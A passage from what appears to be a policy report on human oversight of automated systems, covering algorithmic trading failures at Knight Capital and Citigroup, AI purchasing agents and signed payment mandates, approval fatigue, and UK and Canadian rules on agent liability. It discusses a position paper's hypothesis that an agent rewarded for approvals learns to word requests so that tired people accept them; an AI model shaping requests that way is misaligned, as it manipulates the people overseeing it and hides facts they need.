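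Enforcement is on hold for now. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the 2024 law, and on 27 April a federal court ordered the state not to enforce it until the court had decided whether to suspend it for the rest of the case. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described enforcement as still suspended in October, and Staney reported on 3 December that the hold would last until two weeks after the judge rules. Both treat the order as covering the new law, although the governor signed that law 17 days after the order. The new statute replaces the old one in the same part of Colorado's code but imposes different duties, so the parties may disagree about what the order covers. According to Staney, the November rules are not quite final, although the attorney general has adopted them.

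An employer that did nothing because of the hold would be taking a risk. The order restrains the attorney general but doesn't repeal the statute, and if the state won a ruling, companies would have two weeks to build a review process that they say takes a year.

The federal government could also try to remove the law. The US Department of Justice is involved in the xAI case, and a presidential order of December 2025 directed it to challenge state AI laws in court. But the order cannot override a state statute by itself, and Congress has passed no law that pre-empts Colorado's. The statute already accommodates some federal rules. It requires no disclosure that federal law prohibits, and a lender can use the refusal notice that federal credit law already requires if it adds the information Colorado requires.

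## Algorithmic trading: oversight by limits and shutdown instead of approval

Trading software can send thousands of orders a second, so nobody can review each one before it reaches the stock exchange. American and European regulators instead require firms to limit what the software can do, watch it while it runs and be able to stop it. People set the limits in advance and then step in when something goes wrong, acting as humans on the loop. At Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, people were watching but automatic limits were missing or too loose, and both firms lost millions of dollars within an hour.

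Trading counts as algorithmic in the EU when software determines at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, now considers professional trading without algorithms an exception. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that a firm cannot avoid the rules by having a trader authorise each order, because software has still chosen part of it. In California, by contrast, a hiring decision can fall outside the state's rules if a competent person is involved.

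### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the failure that followed to an old function called Power Peg.

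Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test Power Peg again. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On that server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer stopped after filling the customer's order.

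From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

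Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. At the average pace of that morning, the position would have passed the limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

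Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule, which covers brokers with direct access to exchanges. The penalty was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so other brokers had much more reason to fear a similar loss than a similar fine.

Yet a firm may learn only a narrow lesson even from a loss. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate live price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

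### Five controls, from fastest to slowest

The Market Access Rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), already applied to Knight in 2012. It sets general requirements and leaves brokers to choose the details. The EU's technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific. The table combines the main controls in both.

| Control | What software does | What people do |
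|---|---|---|
| Checks before each order | Blocks orders with an abnormal price, value or size | Set the parameters and authorise rare exceptions |
| Limits on total exposure | Blocks orders that would take the firm past its credit, capital or risk limits | Set the limits and adjust them |
| Live monitoring | In the EU, raises an alert within five seconds | Watch, interpret the alerts and respond |
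| Shutdown | In the EU, cancels any or all unexecuted orders immediately | Decide when to use it |
| Testing and sign-off | Runs the tests | Design the tests, approve new algorithms and certify or validate the controls each year |

The checks before each order have to work without a person. The EU standard requires "price collars", which block orders outside a set price range, as well as maximum values and volumes for each order and a cap on the number of messages. The American rule also requires brokers to reject orders that appear to be duplicates. If an EU firm still wants to send an order that its controls have blocked, risk management staff must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. This is allowed only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. A person therefore approves only these few orders, and the rest don't have to wait.

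**Limits on total exposure.** Thousands of small orders can each pass these checks and still add up to a disaster, as they did at Knight. A limit on the total prevents this however long the staff take to react. Let *r* be the exposure that a faulty system adds per second, *a* the number of seconds before an alert, and *h* the number of seconds a person then needs to understand the problem and stop the system. Without an automatic limit, the exposure reaches

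*r* × (*a* + *h*).

At Knight, *r* averaged about $2.5 million per second. If an alert had appeared after five seconds and someone had stopped the router two minutes later, Knight would have built up about $310 million in unwanted positions. An automatic limit of $50 million would have stopped the router after about 20 seconds, even if nobody was watching.

The EU standard also requires an "execution throttle". After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. In Baum and Laux's terms, that employee is a gate for restarting the software but not for individual orders. If staff miss a malfunction, trading still stops once the strategy reaches that limit, whereas at Knight it continued.

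In the EU, the trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it live, and so must risk staff who don't report to that trader and have the authority to challenge them. Alerts must come within five seconds to be effective, according to a recital in the parallel standard for trading venues, on EUR-Lex. At Knight's pace, about 7,400 trades would have gone through in that time, so an alert cannot replace a block. Alerts help with problems that no limit covers, such as an algorithm that trades normal amounts at normal prices for the wrong customer.

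Shutdown, which the EU standard calls "kill functionality", cancels only orders that the market hasn't yet filled. To use it selectively, a firm must be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind every order. Someone still has to deal with the shares the firm has already bought, so the standard requires the firm to have a plan for managing these positions and shutting down without disrupting the market, and to test that plan every year.

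Before an EU firm introduces an algorithm, someone chosen by senior management must authorise it, and the firm must set limits on the algorithm's orders, positions and markets. The firm must test its systems every year at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The risk staff write a validation report, which senior management must approve. American brokers must review their controls at least annually, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

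Certification can easily become a formality. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of certifying that its controls complied. This was a drafting mistake that the chief executive didn't notice, and eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar mistake. More seriously, in the earlier reviews staff had mostly listed Knight's existing controls and checked that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

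### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value, and created a basket worth $444 billion. The firm later received fines from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees British financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large banks and investment firms.

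According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a missing data feed made the mistake harder to see. The software substituted −1 for the price, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 were *hard blocks*, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were *soft blocks*, all of which the trader overrode without scrolling down. A second pop-up showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

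| What happened to the order | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected some orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended more after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders that no control suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
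| Shares sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Hard blocks and suspensions stopped about $411 billion of the $444 billion, but the rest still pushed an index of European shares outside Britain down just over 4 percent within five minutes and lost Citigroup $48 million. The loss could have been much larger if the trader had not chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day.

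Two teams were supposed to monitor these trades. One was on scheduled leave and had handed its work to a desk that normally watched clients' orders. That desk didn't escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why. The other team's system had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

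The trader found the mistake at 09:07 by opening a separate risk system. It showed a fast-growing position of $800 million that would gain if shares fell, when it should have shown one of about $1.1 billion that would gain if they rose. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10, about 14 minutes after placing it. The child-protection staff in Allegheny County also caught errors by looking at records other than the score on their screens.

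The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. Together, the fines exceeded the trading loss. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. In May of that year, staff monitoring another trade had overlooked a rejected sell order until it was too late, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The monitoring system had not ranked its alerts by size, so expensive problems were not distinguished from trivial ones.

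### Why a hard limit works when a pop-up does not

The first pop-up was badly designed. Reading all its warnings would have meant scrolling through 40 screens and taken 36 minutes at three seconds per warning. The only warning about the basket's total size was that the software could not calculate it. The second pop-up was much clearer. It showed a single total, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended, but the trader clicked "OK".

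Traders probably get used to clicking through such warnings. A soft block must be low enough to catch doubtful orders, so it will also flag many good ones. Citigroup's soft block for orders in a single stock was $50 million, which a large bank can exceed for ordinary reasons. If 99 of every 100 warnings concern orders the trader intended, clicking "override" is almost always right, and the hundredth warning looks like all the others. The pop-up also leaves the decision to the person who has just made the mistake and believes the order is correct.

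A hard limit lets someone other than the trader decide in advance, under less pressure, which orders to block. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit for whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 it stood at $4 billion. The London basket was 111 times that size. The FCA found that the same limit in London would have cancelled every order, so nobody would have had to notice the error that morning. Citigroup added the limit in London 11 days after the error.

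ESMA now draws the same distinction for the whole EU. It doesn't count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it, and it says traders must not get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller pieces. Firms must have hard blocks, while ESMA only recommends soft ones. It suggests making soft blocks harder to dismiss, for example by having the trader re-enter the order's details. That might have helped at Citigroup, especially if the software had compared the new entry with the value of the basket.

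Hard limits also can't reliably separate mistakes from legitimate orders. An order 60 times too large, worth about $3.5 billion, would still have passed the New York limit. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also block legitimate orders, and a client could lose money while staff arranged an exception. Firms should therefore use hard limits for orders that nobody could plausibly intend and warnings for doubtful ones, as long as there are few enough warnings for staff to read.

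Someone also has to keep the limits up to date. Citigroup's system suspended trading in a share when its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, staff raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent. Nobody reviewed it again until after the 2022 error. A 5 percent threshold would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

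### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

British and EU supervisors have since found that most firms have automatic limits but don't always manage them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade mainly with their own money. All ten had adequate checks before orders went out. But some firms had not recorded who was responsible for these checks, some compliance staff barely understood them, and some firms tested their algorithms against too few market conditions. The FCA required formal attestations from two of the ten to make sure they improved, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

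The market crash of May 2022 prompted ESMA to launch an EU-wide check of the same controls in January 2024 (ESMA, 2024). Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading and risk management, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". This is less favourable than the British finding, though the two reviews covered different firms. Neither regulator published how many mistaken orders were blocked or missed, so outsiders cannot tell how well the controls work. ESMA expects firms to count how often each control is triggered, and publishing even anonymous totals would be useful.

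In February 2026, ESMA responded to these findings with a briefing that gives more detailed guidance, which it describes as non-binding (ESMA, 2026). One recommendation, which would have applied directly to Knight, is that firms check the customer's original order, the smaller orders their software creates from it, and the running total of those smaller orders, so that a faulty algorithm cannot keep trading in a loop.

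Some firms use machine learning to decide what to trade, and conventional software then places the orders, often without human intervention. The AI Act doesn't currently classify this as high-risk, so firms must follow the trading rules but not the oversight duties that will apply to credit scoring. In its briefing, ESMA recommends considering new tests when a firm retrains a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change. Automatic limits have an advantage with such models, because a cap of $4 billion works the same way whether or not anyone understands the reason for a trade.

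### A wrongly refused tenant

Limits and shutdown suit trading because software can count the money at risk within seconds. Spending limits for AI purchasing agents depend on this too. Unfair refusals are much harder to count. Suppose a large landlord's screening software handles 1,000 applications a month and normally refuses 400. It also wrongly refuses ten people a month because it confuses them with namesakes who have been evicted. The landlord lets the flats to other people and loses nothing. The ten applicants look elsewhere, and most never learn what happened.

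Live monitoring of the refusal rate can protect tenants from a sudden breakdown, but not from a small, steady error like this one. With 1,000 applications a month and a 40 percent refusal rate, chance alone typically moves the monthly number of refusals by about 15 in either direction. An alarm set at three times that amount would need about 46 extra refusals, so ten would almost never trigger it. If a data feed failed and the software started refusing everybody, the landlord could detect the fault quickly, because twenty refusals in a row would be practically impossible by chance.

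The landlord also has less reason than a trading firm to look for mistakes. Knight paid for its own error, although its orders also gave some other investors worse prices. Even in trading, oversight is slower when the harm falls on others. The EU standard gives firms until the next trading day to generate alerts about signs of market manipulation, and staff then have to investigate them. The FCA found that in some firms a few employees had to handle a large number of these alerts.

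Clear responsibility would be easier to copy from trading. An EU trading firm must be able to trace every order, and it remains fully responsible for software it buys. When a tenant is rejected, the landlord, the screening company and the supplier of court records may each be able to blame another. A law could make the landlord responsible for the refusal and require the landlord to record the software version, the data source and the employee in charge. This would add almost no time to each application.

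The main cost of shutting down trading software is usually lost business, but if a landlord shuts down its screening software, applicants may wait for weeks unless employees can take over. The landlord could instead stop only the refusals, so that the software keeps approving applicants and sends the remaining cases to staff.

An execution throttle could work similarly for account suspensions. Suppose one of Uber's fraud rules normally suspends 20 drivers a day, and a faulty app update makes 2,000 honest drivers appear to be taking detours. If the software had to pause after 60 suspensions until an employee checked the rule, the other 1,940 drivers could keep working. The first 60 would still be suspended by mistake, and the throttle wouldn't help drivers whom the rule wrongly suspends on an ordinary day.

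## AI agents that buy on a customer's behalf

An AI purchasing agent is software that takes an instruction such as "find me a flight to Lisbon", searches for offers, chooses one and can pay for it. Like a trading algorithm, it can work under a hard spending limit, which caps what a mistake costs. But it can stay within the limit and still buy something the customer didn't want. The customer could prevent that by approving every step, but would then be doing much of the shopping herself. Payment companies have therefore developed ways for customers to consent in advance, while British regulators have concentrated on who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake.

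### Four points of consent

Priya, a hypothetical nurse in Leeds, wants to fly to Lisbon for a weekend in March. Cheap fares often appear and sell out during her shifts, so she asks an AI agent to book one. The agent turns her request into conditions, searches the airlines, puts a flight in a basket and pays. She could consent at any of four points.

| What Priya approves | What she knows by then | What she leaves to the agent |
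|---|---|---|
| The task: a weekend in Lisbon in March | Only what she asked for | Flight, price and ticket conditions |
| The budget: up to £250 | The most she can lose | Flight and ticket conditions |
| The basket: a particular flight for £180 | The flight, the price and, if she reads them, the conditions | Paying |
| The payment: £180 from a particular card | The final total as well | Nothing |

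A customer who consents later in a purchase knows more about what she is agreeing to, but she has to be available at that moment. Suppose an agent is buying her a ticket while she is at work. If it needs her approval for the basket or the payment, she is a human in the loop, and the fare may sell out before her shift ends. If she approves only the task and the budget, the agent can buy at once. She can still monitor it through alerts on her phone, but if the ticket is non-refundable, an alert comes too late for her to undo the purchase.

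Agents still often choose badly. In a test that Visa (2026) published in November, 22 AI models tried to buy things like televisions and laptops for simulated customers who didn't state all their needs at first. To pass, a model had to find out the unstated needs by asking, and then buy a suitable product or decide to buy nothing. The models passed 57.2 percent of runs, and the best passed 82.2 percent. Of the failed runs, 54 percent still ended in a purchase, which is about 23 percent of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, since a model also failed if it hadn't asked enough questions. The tasks were harder than reordering the same detergent, so the error rate for routine shopping is probably lower.

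Having the customer approve the basket would catch some of these mistakes. She would notice a television that cost twice her budget, but might not notice that it couldn't play her family videos in the right format. She used an agent partly to avoid checking such things.

### How a signed mandate records consent

A seller that receives an agent's order needs to know that a real customer authorised it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of technical rules for proving this. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express, supported its launch in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. The first version covered only purchases that a person was present to approve (AP2). The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases made while the customer is away.

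AP2 stores consent in *mandates*, which are digitally signed records that nobody can alter without invalidating the signature. A Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy particular items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. Both contain a code computed from the seller's signed basket, so if someone changes the price afterwards, the code no longer matches.

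If Priya is present, she sees the final basket and signs both mandates herself. If she is away, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts "open" mandates, which contain conditions instead of a finished basket.
2. Priya reads the conditions and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code and not by a language model.
3. The agent finds a flight, and the airline signs a basket with the price and details.
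4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that flight with its own digital key, which Priya's open mandates name.
5. The airline checks the basket against her conditions, and her wallet provider checks the payment. Each sale produces signed receipts.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Ordinary code has to do all the checking, so a language model can't decide that £260 is close enough to £250. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. The agent must not present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, so it can't buy two flights with one permission.

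The weak point is the first step, where the agent works out what the customer wants. The specification deliberately leaves this step out, so a valid mandate can contain the wrong conditions. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol explained* describes conditions that name allowed sellers and acceptable items. Developers can add new kinds, but each needs a rule that software can apply. "Refundable tickets only" works if airlines state refundability in a standard field. For "a flight that isn't too early", the agent has to choose a specific time, and it may choose the wrong one.

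Visa and Mastercard give the agent a *token* instead of the card number. This is a substitute number that the network can tie to one agent and to the cardholder's limits. Mastercard has also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, a signed record of what the customer authorised. According to Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol*, both Verifiable Intent and AP2 went in May 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on payments, reports agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, so the two rivals may end up with a common format. For now, the competing systems don't work together and the way to cancel an agent's permission differs between platforms, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

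### Few people let agents pay

Visa is still expanding its agent products. It launched a new version of its agent wallet, Visa CLI, in late November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026). It also plans to open its European Agentic Ready programme to merchants and payment providers (IT Finanzmagazin, *Visa erweitert Agentic-Ready-Programm auf Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister*, 2026).

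Actual use is much smaller than this activity suggests. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in September that people were using AI to shop but not yet giving it control of payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven't*, 2026). In October he said agent purchases would remain "very small" compared with Visa's whole business through 2027 (Hobart-Williams, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions*, 2026). Research that Mastercard cited in July put agents' share of global online purchases at 0.4 percent by number and 0.2 percent by value, so the average agent purchase is worth about half as much as the average online purchase.

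China may be different, since Mills reports that Alipay's system processed 120 million agent-initiated transactions in one week of February 2026. But he doesn't say how many of those customers confirmed the payment themselves, and an agent that prepares an order for the customer to approve with one tap is much less autonomous than one that buys without asking.

### A cheap ticket that Priya can't change

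Before her shift, Priya tells the agent that she wants to spend under £250 and that her rota might still change. The agent drafts a mandate with the dates, the route and the £250 cap. She reads it, sees nothing wrong and signs. Later, the agent finds two tickets for the same flight, a non-refundable one for £180 and a flexible one for £240, and buys the cheaper one. The following week her manager moves her shifts, and she loses £180.

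The spending cap limited Priya's possible loss to £250. Every check passed, and the receipts prove that the airline received a valid mandate and the flight met all the conditions. In a dispute, these records help the airline more than they help Priya. Her useful evidence is the sentence about her rota, which is in her chat with the agent but not in the mandate. AP2 leaves others to resolve disputes.

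To catch the mistake, she would have had to notice that a condition was missing, though one could still say the mistake was hers because she approved the conditions. The Citigroup trader who overlooked an order thousands of times too large had an easier error to catch, because the wrong total was on the screen.

The cheaper ticket costs £180 whether or not she travels, while the flexible one costs £240 if she travels and nothing if she cancels. The flexible ticket is therefore better if the chance that she cancels is above one in four. Only Priya can estimate that chance. The agent could have asked her before she left for work, "May I buy a ticket that you can't cancel?" Answering would have taken her a few seconds, and the agent could still have bought the ticket at 11 a.m. Asking her at 11 would have been worse, because she was with a patient.

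### Why people stop reading approval requests

Suppose a household agent makes 30 purchases a month and asks its owner to confirm the seller, product, delivery, basket and payment for each one. That makes 150 requests. If two purchases are wrong and each mistake shows up in one request, the owner should approve the other 148. At ten seconds each, the requests take only 25 minutes a month. The delays are a bigger problem, because the agent has to wait for an answer whenever its owner is asleep, driving or at work. An owner who has correctly approved 70 requests in a row also has little reason to read the next one carefully.

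*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, calls the result "approval fatigue". It points out that the user of an agent wants the task finished but is also supposed to look for reasons to stop it. Priya wants her flight, whereas a loan officer who reviews refusals has no wish for a particular loan to go through.

The best figures come from programming, where agents ask permission to change files or run commands. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approved 93 percent of these requests. That could mean users had stopped reading the requests, or that most of the requests were harmless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, another Anthropic study from that year, found that new users let the agent work without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while users who had used it for about 750 sessions did so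 in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in.

That is encouraging for programmers, who can read the agent's work and usually undo it, but less so for shoppers, who may have no chance to interrupt a four-second purchase. The position paper is more pessimistic even about programmers. It cites research in which experienced developers relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and accepted code because it passed automatic tests. Its other evidence is less directly relevant. For example, a 2025 study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this is little help in judging whether shoppers would notice that an agent had chosen the wrong items.

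The paper's most original point is that an agent may learn to write requests that tired people accept if its developer counts each approval as a success in training. "Great fare to Lisbon, £70 under budget!" would probably get more approvals than "This ticket is non-refundable", even though Priya needs the second sentence. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened. A developer could reduce the risk by also counting returns, cancellations and complaints.

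The paper recommends limits on what an agent may do without asking, so that people receive fewer requests and save their attention for decisions that need judgment. It also suggests that agents finish a set of related tasks and present it for review as a whole. This works well for a basket of groceries, where the customer can see that the agent has ordered pasta but no sauce, but badly for unrelated decisions, as Cigna's batches of 50 insurance claims showed. A company could also test its purchasing staff with planted errors, as a lender could test its loan officers, but few consumers would accept planted errors from their wallet app.

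People may not want these remedies. The paper acknowledges early evidence that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less. Regulators have a reason to take an interest, because an agent provider that adds useful friction could lose customers to one that doesn't.

### What British businesses must do when they use agents

Sellers use agents too, to answer questions, recommend products and decide on refunds. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British consumer law, published guidance for these sellers, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, on 9 March 2026. It states that a business is responsible for its agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund, the shop therefore can't send the customer to its software supplier.

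The CMA expects a business to:

- tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions;
- train and test the agent so that it respects refund and cancellation rights and doesn't mislead people;
- check its work regularly, with a "human in the loop";
- correct problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with many people or with vulnerable ones.

In the CMA's examples, the "human in the loop" is a person with appropriate experience who regularly reviews the agent's exchanges with customers, along with complaints and feedback, but does not approve each answer. If the agent repeatedly fails to account for the shop's extended returns period, the reviewer has the agent's instructions changed. This reviewer is therefore a human on the loop, whose corrections mostly help future customers.

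Reviewing a sample of an agent's decisions takes little staff time. If a retailer's agent handles 10,000 refund requests a week and each review takes two minutes, checking them all would take 333 hours, but checking 300 would take only ten. The retailer has to choose the 300 carefully, however. If the extended returns period matters in only 1 percent of requests, a random sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and the reviewer could easily miss a pattern in how the agent handles them.

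One of the CMA's examples, a business that uses AI to find deals, also fits Priya's agent. The business must return results that match the customer's criteria, and must disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. If the agent's provider earns a commission from the airline, the provider should tell Priya. It is less clear whether a remark about a rota counts as a criterion, but routinely ignoring such remarks would be hard to defend.

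The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC explains in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, but it indicates how the CMA will use its powers. The CMA can now enforce consumer law without first going to court and can fine a business up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. HSF Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026) notes that these powers apply to an agent's conduct just as they do to a person's.

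### What the Mills Review concluded

Sheldon Mills, a departing senior FCA official, published his review of AI in retail finance in July 2026. It describes five roles a person can play, from operating AI as a tool to observing it while it acts within agreed limits. Mills considers the FCA's overall framework sound and doesn't ask for a new regime, but he thinks fully autonomous AI is unlikely to fit it well. He expects firms to automate routine, reversible tasks more fully and to apply stronger controls to actions that are high-value or important to the customer.

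His survey of 5,026 British adults asked whether they would use AI to manage their money. As the AI became more independent, fewer said yes:

| What the AI would do | Would definitely or probably use it |
|---|---|
| Review accounts and recommend actions | 36% |
| Take actions, asking permission each time | 30% |
| Act by itself on preset instructions or goals | 20% |

Asking for permission each time seems to reassure relatively few people, though most survey respondents had never tried such services. Willingness to use an AI that asks first was only 10 percentage points higher than for one that acts alone, and 64 percent would not use, or were unsure about using, even an AI that only makes recommendations. Two-thirds worried about a lack of protection if something went wrong. One focus-group member asked, "If it does something and it cost me loads of money, am I protected?"

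Mills concludes that a lack of confidence and perceived risk hold people back more than the technology does. But agents failed four times in ten in Visa's test, which gives customers good reason to lack confidence and suggests that the technology is partly responsible.

Mills argues that agents can act over days or weeks only if customers can give them limited, revocable permission and firms can verify it instantly. Britain has no standard way to do this. It doesn't require agents to identify themselves, has no register of the companies that run them, and wrote its payment rules for people who approve each payment. Mills recommends that the FCA lead work on a framework covering permission, identity, control and liability. He would prefer to include it in the FCA's existing work on Open Finance, which lets customers share their financial data between firms. He admits that agents may become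 widespread before the framework is ready.

Approval requests multiply when liability is unclear. A bank that doesn't know who will pay for a third-party agent's mistake will sensibly ask the customer to confirm every step, because the confirmation protects the bank whether or not the customer reads it. Clear rules about who pays could remove many pointless requests, but they would also have to stop firms from using a click to shift the loss to the customer.

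The Mills Review doesn't bind the FCA. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* reported that within three to six months the FCA would reconsider which activities it regulates, and that it would publish examples of good and poor practice by the end of 2026.

### The airline that blamed its chatbot

A Canadian case shows how a company can be held responsible for a chatbot's answers without anyone approving them first. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He did so, but the airline refused the reduction because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

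In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, called this "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, for a total of about C$812 with interest and fees.

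A chatbot would be pointless if an employee had to approve every answer. An airline that would have to pay for wrong answers has a reason to test its chatbot, correct it and perhaps confine it to quoting the official policy, and it can choose the cheapest combination that works. A law requiring human approval would force the airline to use one expensive method.

The Air Canada ruling is well known but narrow. As a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts. It also depended on fault. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a defence.

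### When the customer's own agent makes the mistake

Moffatt dealt with the airline's software, whereas Priya's own agent bought her ticket. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed that situation in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. Countries can adopt a model law in whole or in part, and it binds nobody until they do.

Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed each step. If the buyer and seller have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated purchase is, that procedure applies, and the AP2 checks might qualify as one. Otherwise, the model law attributes the action to the person who used the system to carry it out, so it treats Priya as the buyer of the flight.

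It makes an exception for actions that the buyer could not reasonably have expected. The seller can't rely on such an action if it knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. If Priya's agent had bought 40 seats on the same flight in her name, she could not have expected it and the airline should have realised that something was wrong. The contract for a non-refundable £180 ticket would stand, because airlines sell thousands of them to people who want them and the airline had no reason to suspect a mistake.

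This rule is fair to the airline, which can't read Priya's chat. But it means accountability protects customers much better when the seller uses the agent than when customers do. In Moffatt's case, the company that chose and controlled the software paid for the software's error. Under the model law, Priya bears the loss rather than the airline, although she can't test the agent or change how it drafts mandates. To recover her £180, she would have to claim against the agent's provider, whose terms may exclude such claims as far as the law allows.

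A better arrangement would make the provider pay when its agent ignores a customer's clear instructions. The provider can find out how often that happens and fix it for everybody. It shouldn't have to pay merely because a customer regrets a purchase, or people could use their agents to book several flights and claim back the cost of the ones they didn't need.

### Can responsibility replace required oversight?

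A firm that always paid for its agents' mistakes would pay for a human reviewer whenever the reviewer cost less than the mistakes, and would otherwise skip the review. Liability could therefore replace a legal requirement for human oversight where losses are large and obvious, like those at Knight Capital, which lost its own money. It would work less well where customers lose small amounts, can't prove what happened or can't undo the purchase.

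**Small losses.** Suppose a retailer's agent decides refund requests. A human review costs £1 (*c*), has a 5 percent chance of correcting a wrongful refusal (*q*), and would save the customer £40 each time (*h*). The expected benefit is £2, so the review is worthwhile by the test applied to Colorado's reviews. But the retailer pays only for the refusals that customers successfully challenge. If *s* is the share of wronged customers who recover their loss, the retailer saves money by reviewing only if

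*q* × *s* × *h* > *c*.

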